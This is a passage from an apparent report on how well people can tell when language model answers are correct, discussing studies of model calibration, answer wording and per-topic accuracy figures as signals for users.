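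These results suggest that developers could give users a better signal than the wording of ordinary answers. They don't show how large the gap is for the models people use in late 2026, because GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini are much older and newer models may express doubt differently. A newer model's probabilities can also be a poor guide, as Cohen and colleagues found with ChatGPT-5 on the law school test. The findings on how length and phrasing affect readers may hold for longer, since they depend on people as well as on the model.

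### Accuracy by topic

An overall accuracy figure has limited value for a general-purpose model because it depends heavily on the mix of questions. A figure for each topic would be more specific, though less so than a score for each answer. Suppose a model is right on 90% of geography questions and 50% of sports questions, and a user asks equally many of each. These two figures would give an AUC of about 0.74, close to that of the internal probabilities in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. However, they could not help the user distinguish between answers on the same topic.

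Steyvers and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Warren and colleagues did not give users such figures. Steyvers and colleagues used exam questions from ten topics, so they could have shown one group of participants the model's accuracy on each topic. Familiarity with a topic does not seem to be a substitute for this information. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not detectably better than others at judging when the model's answers were right.
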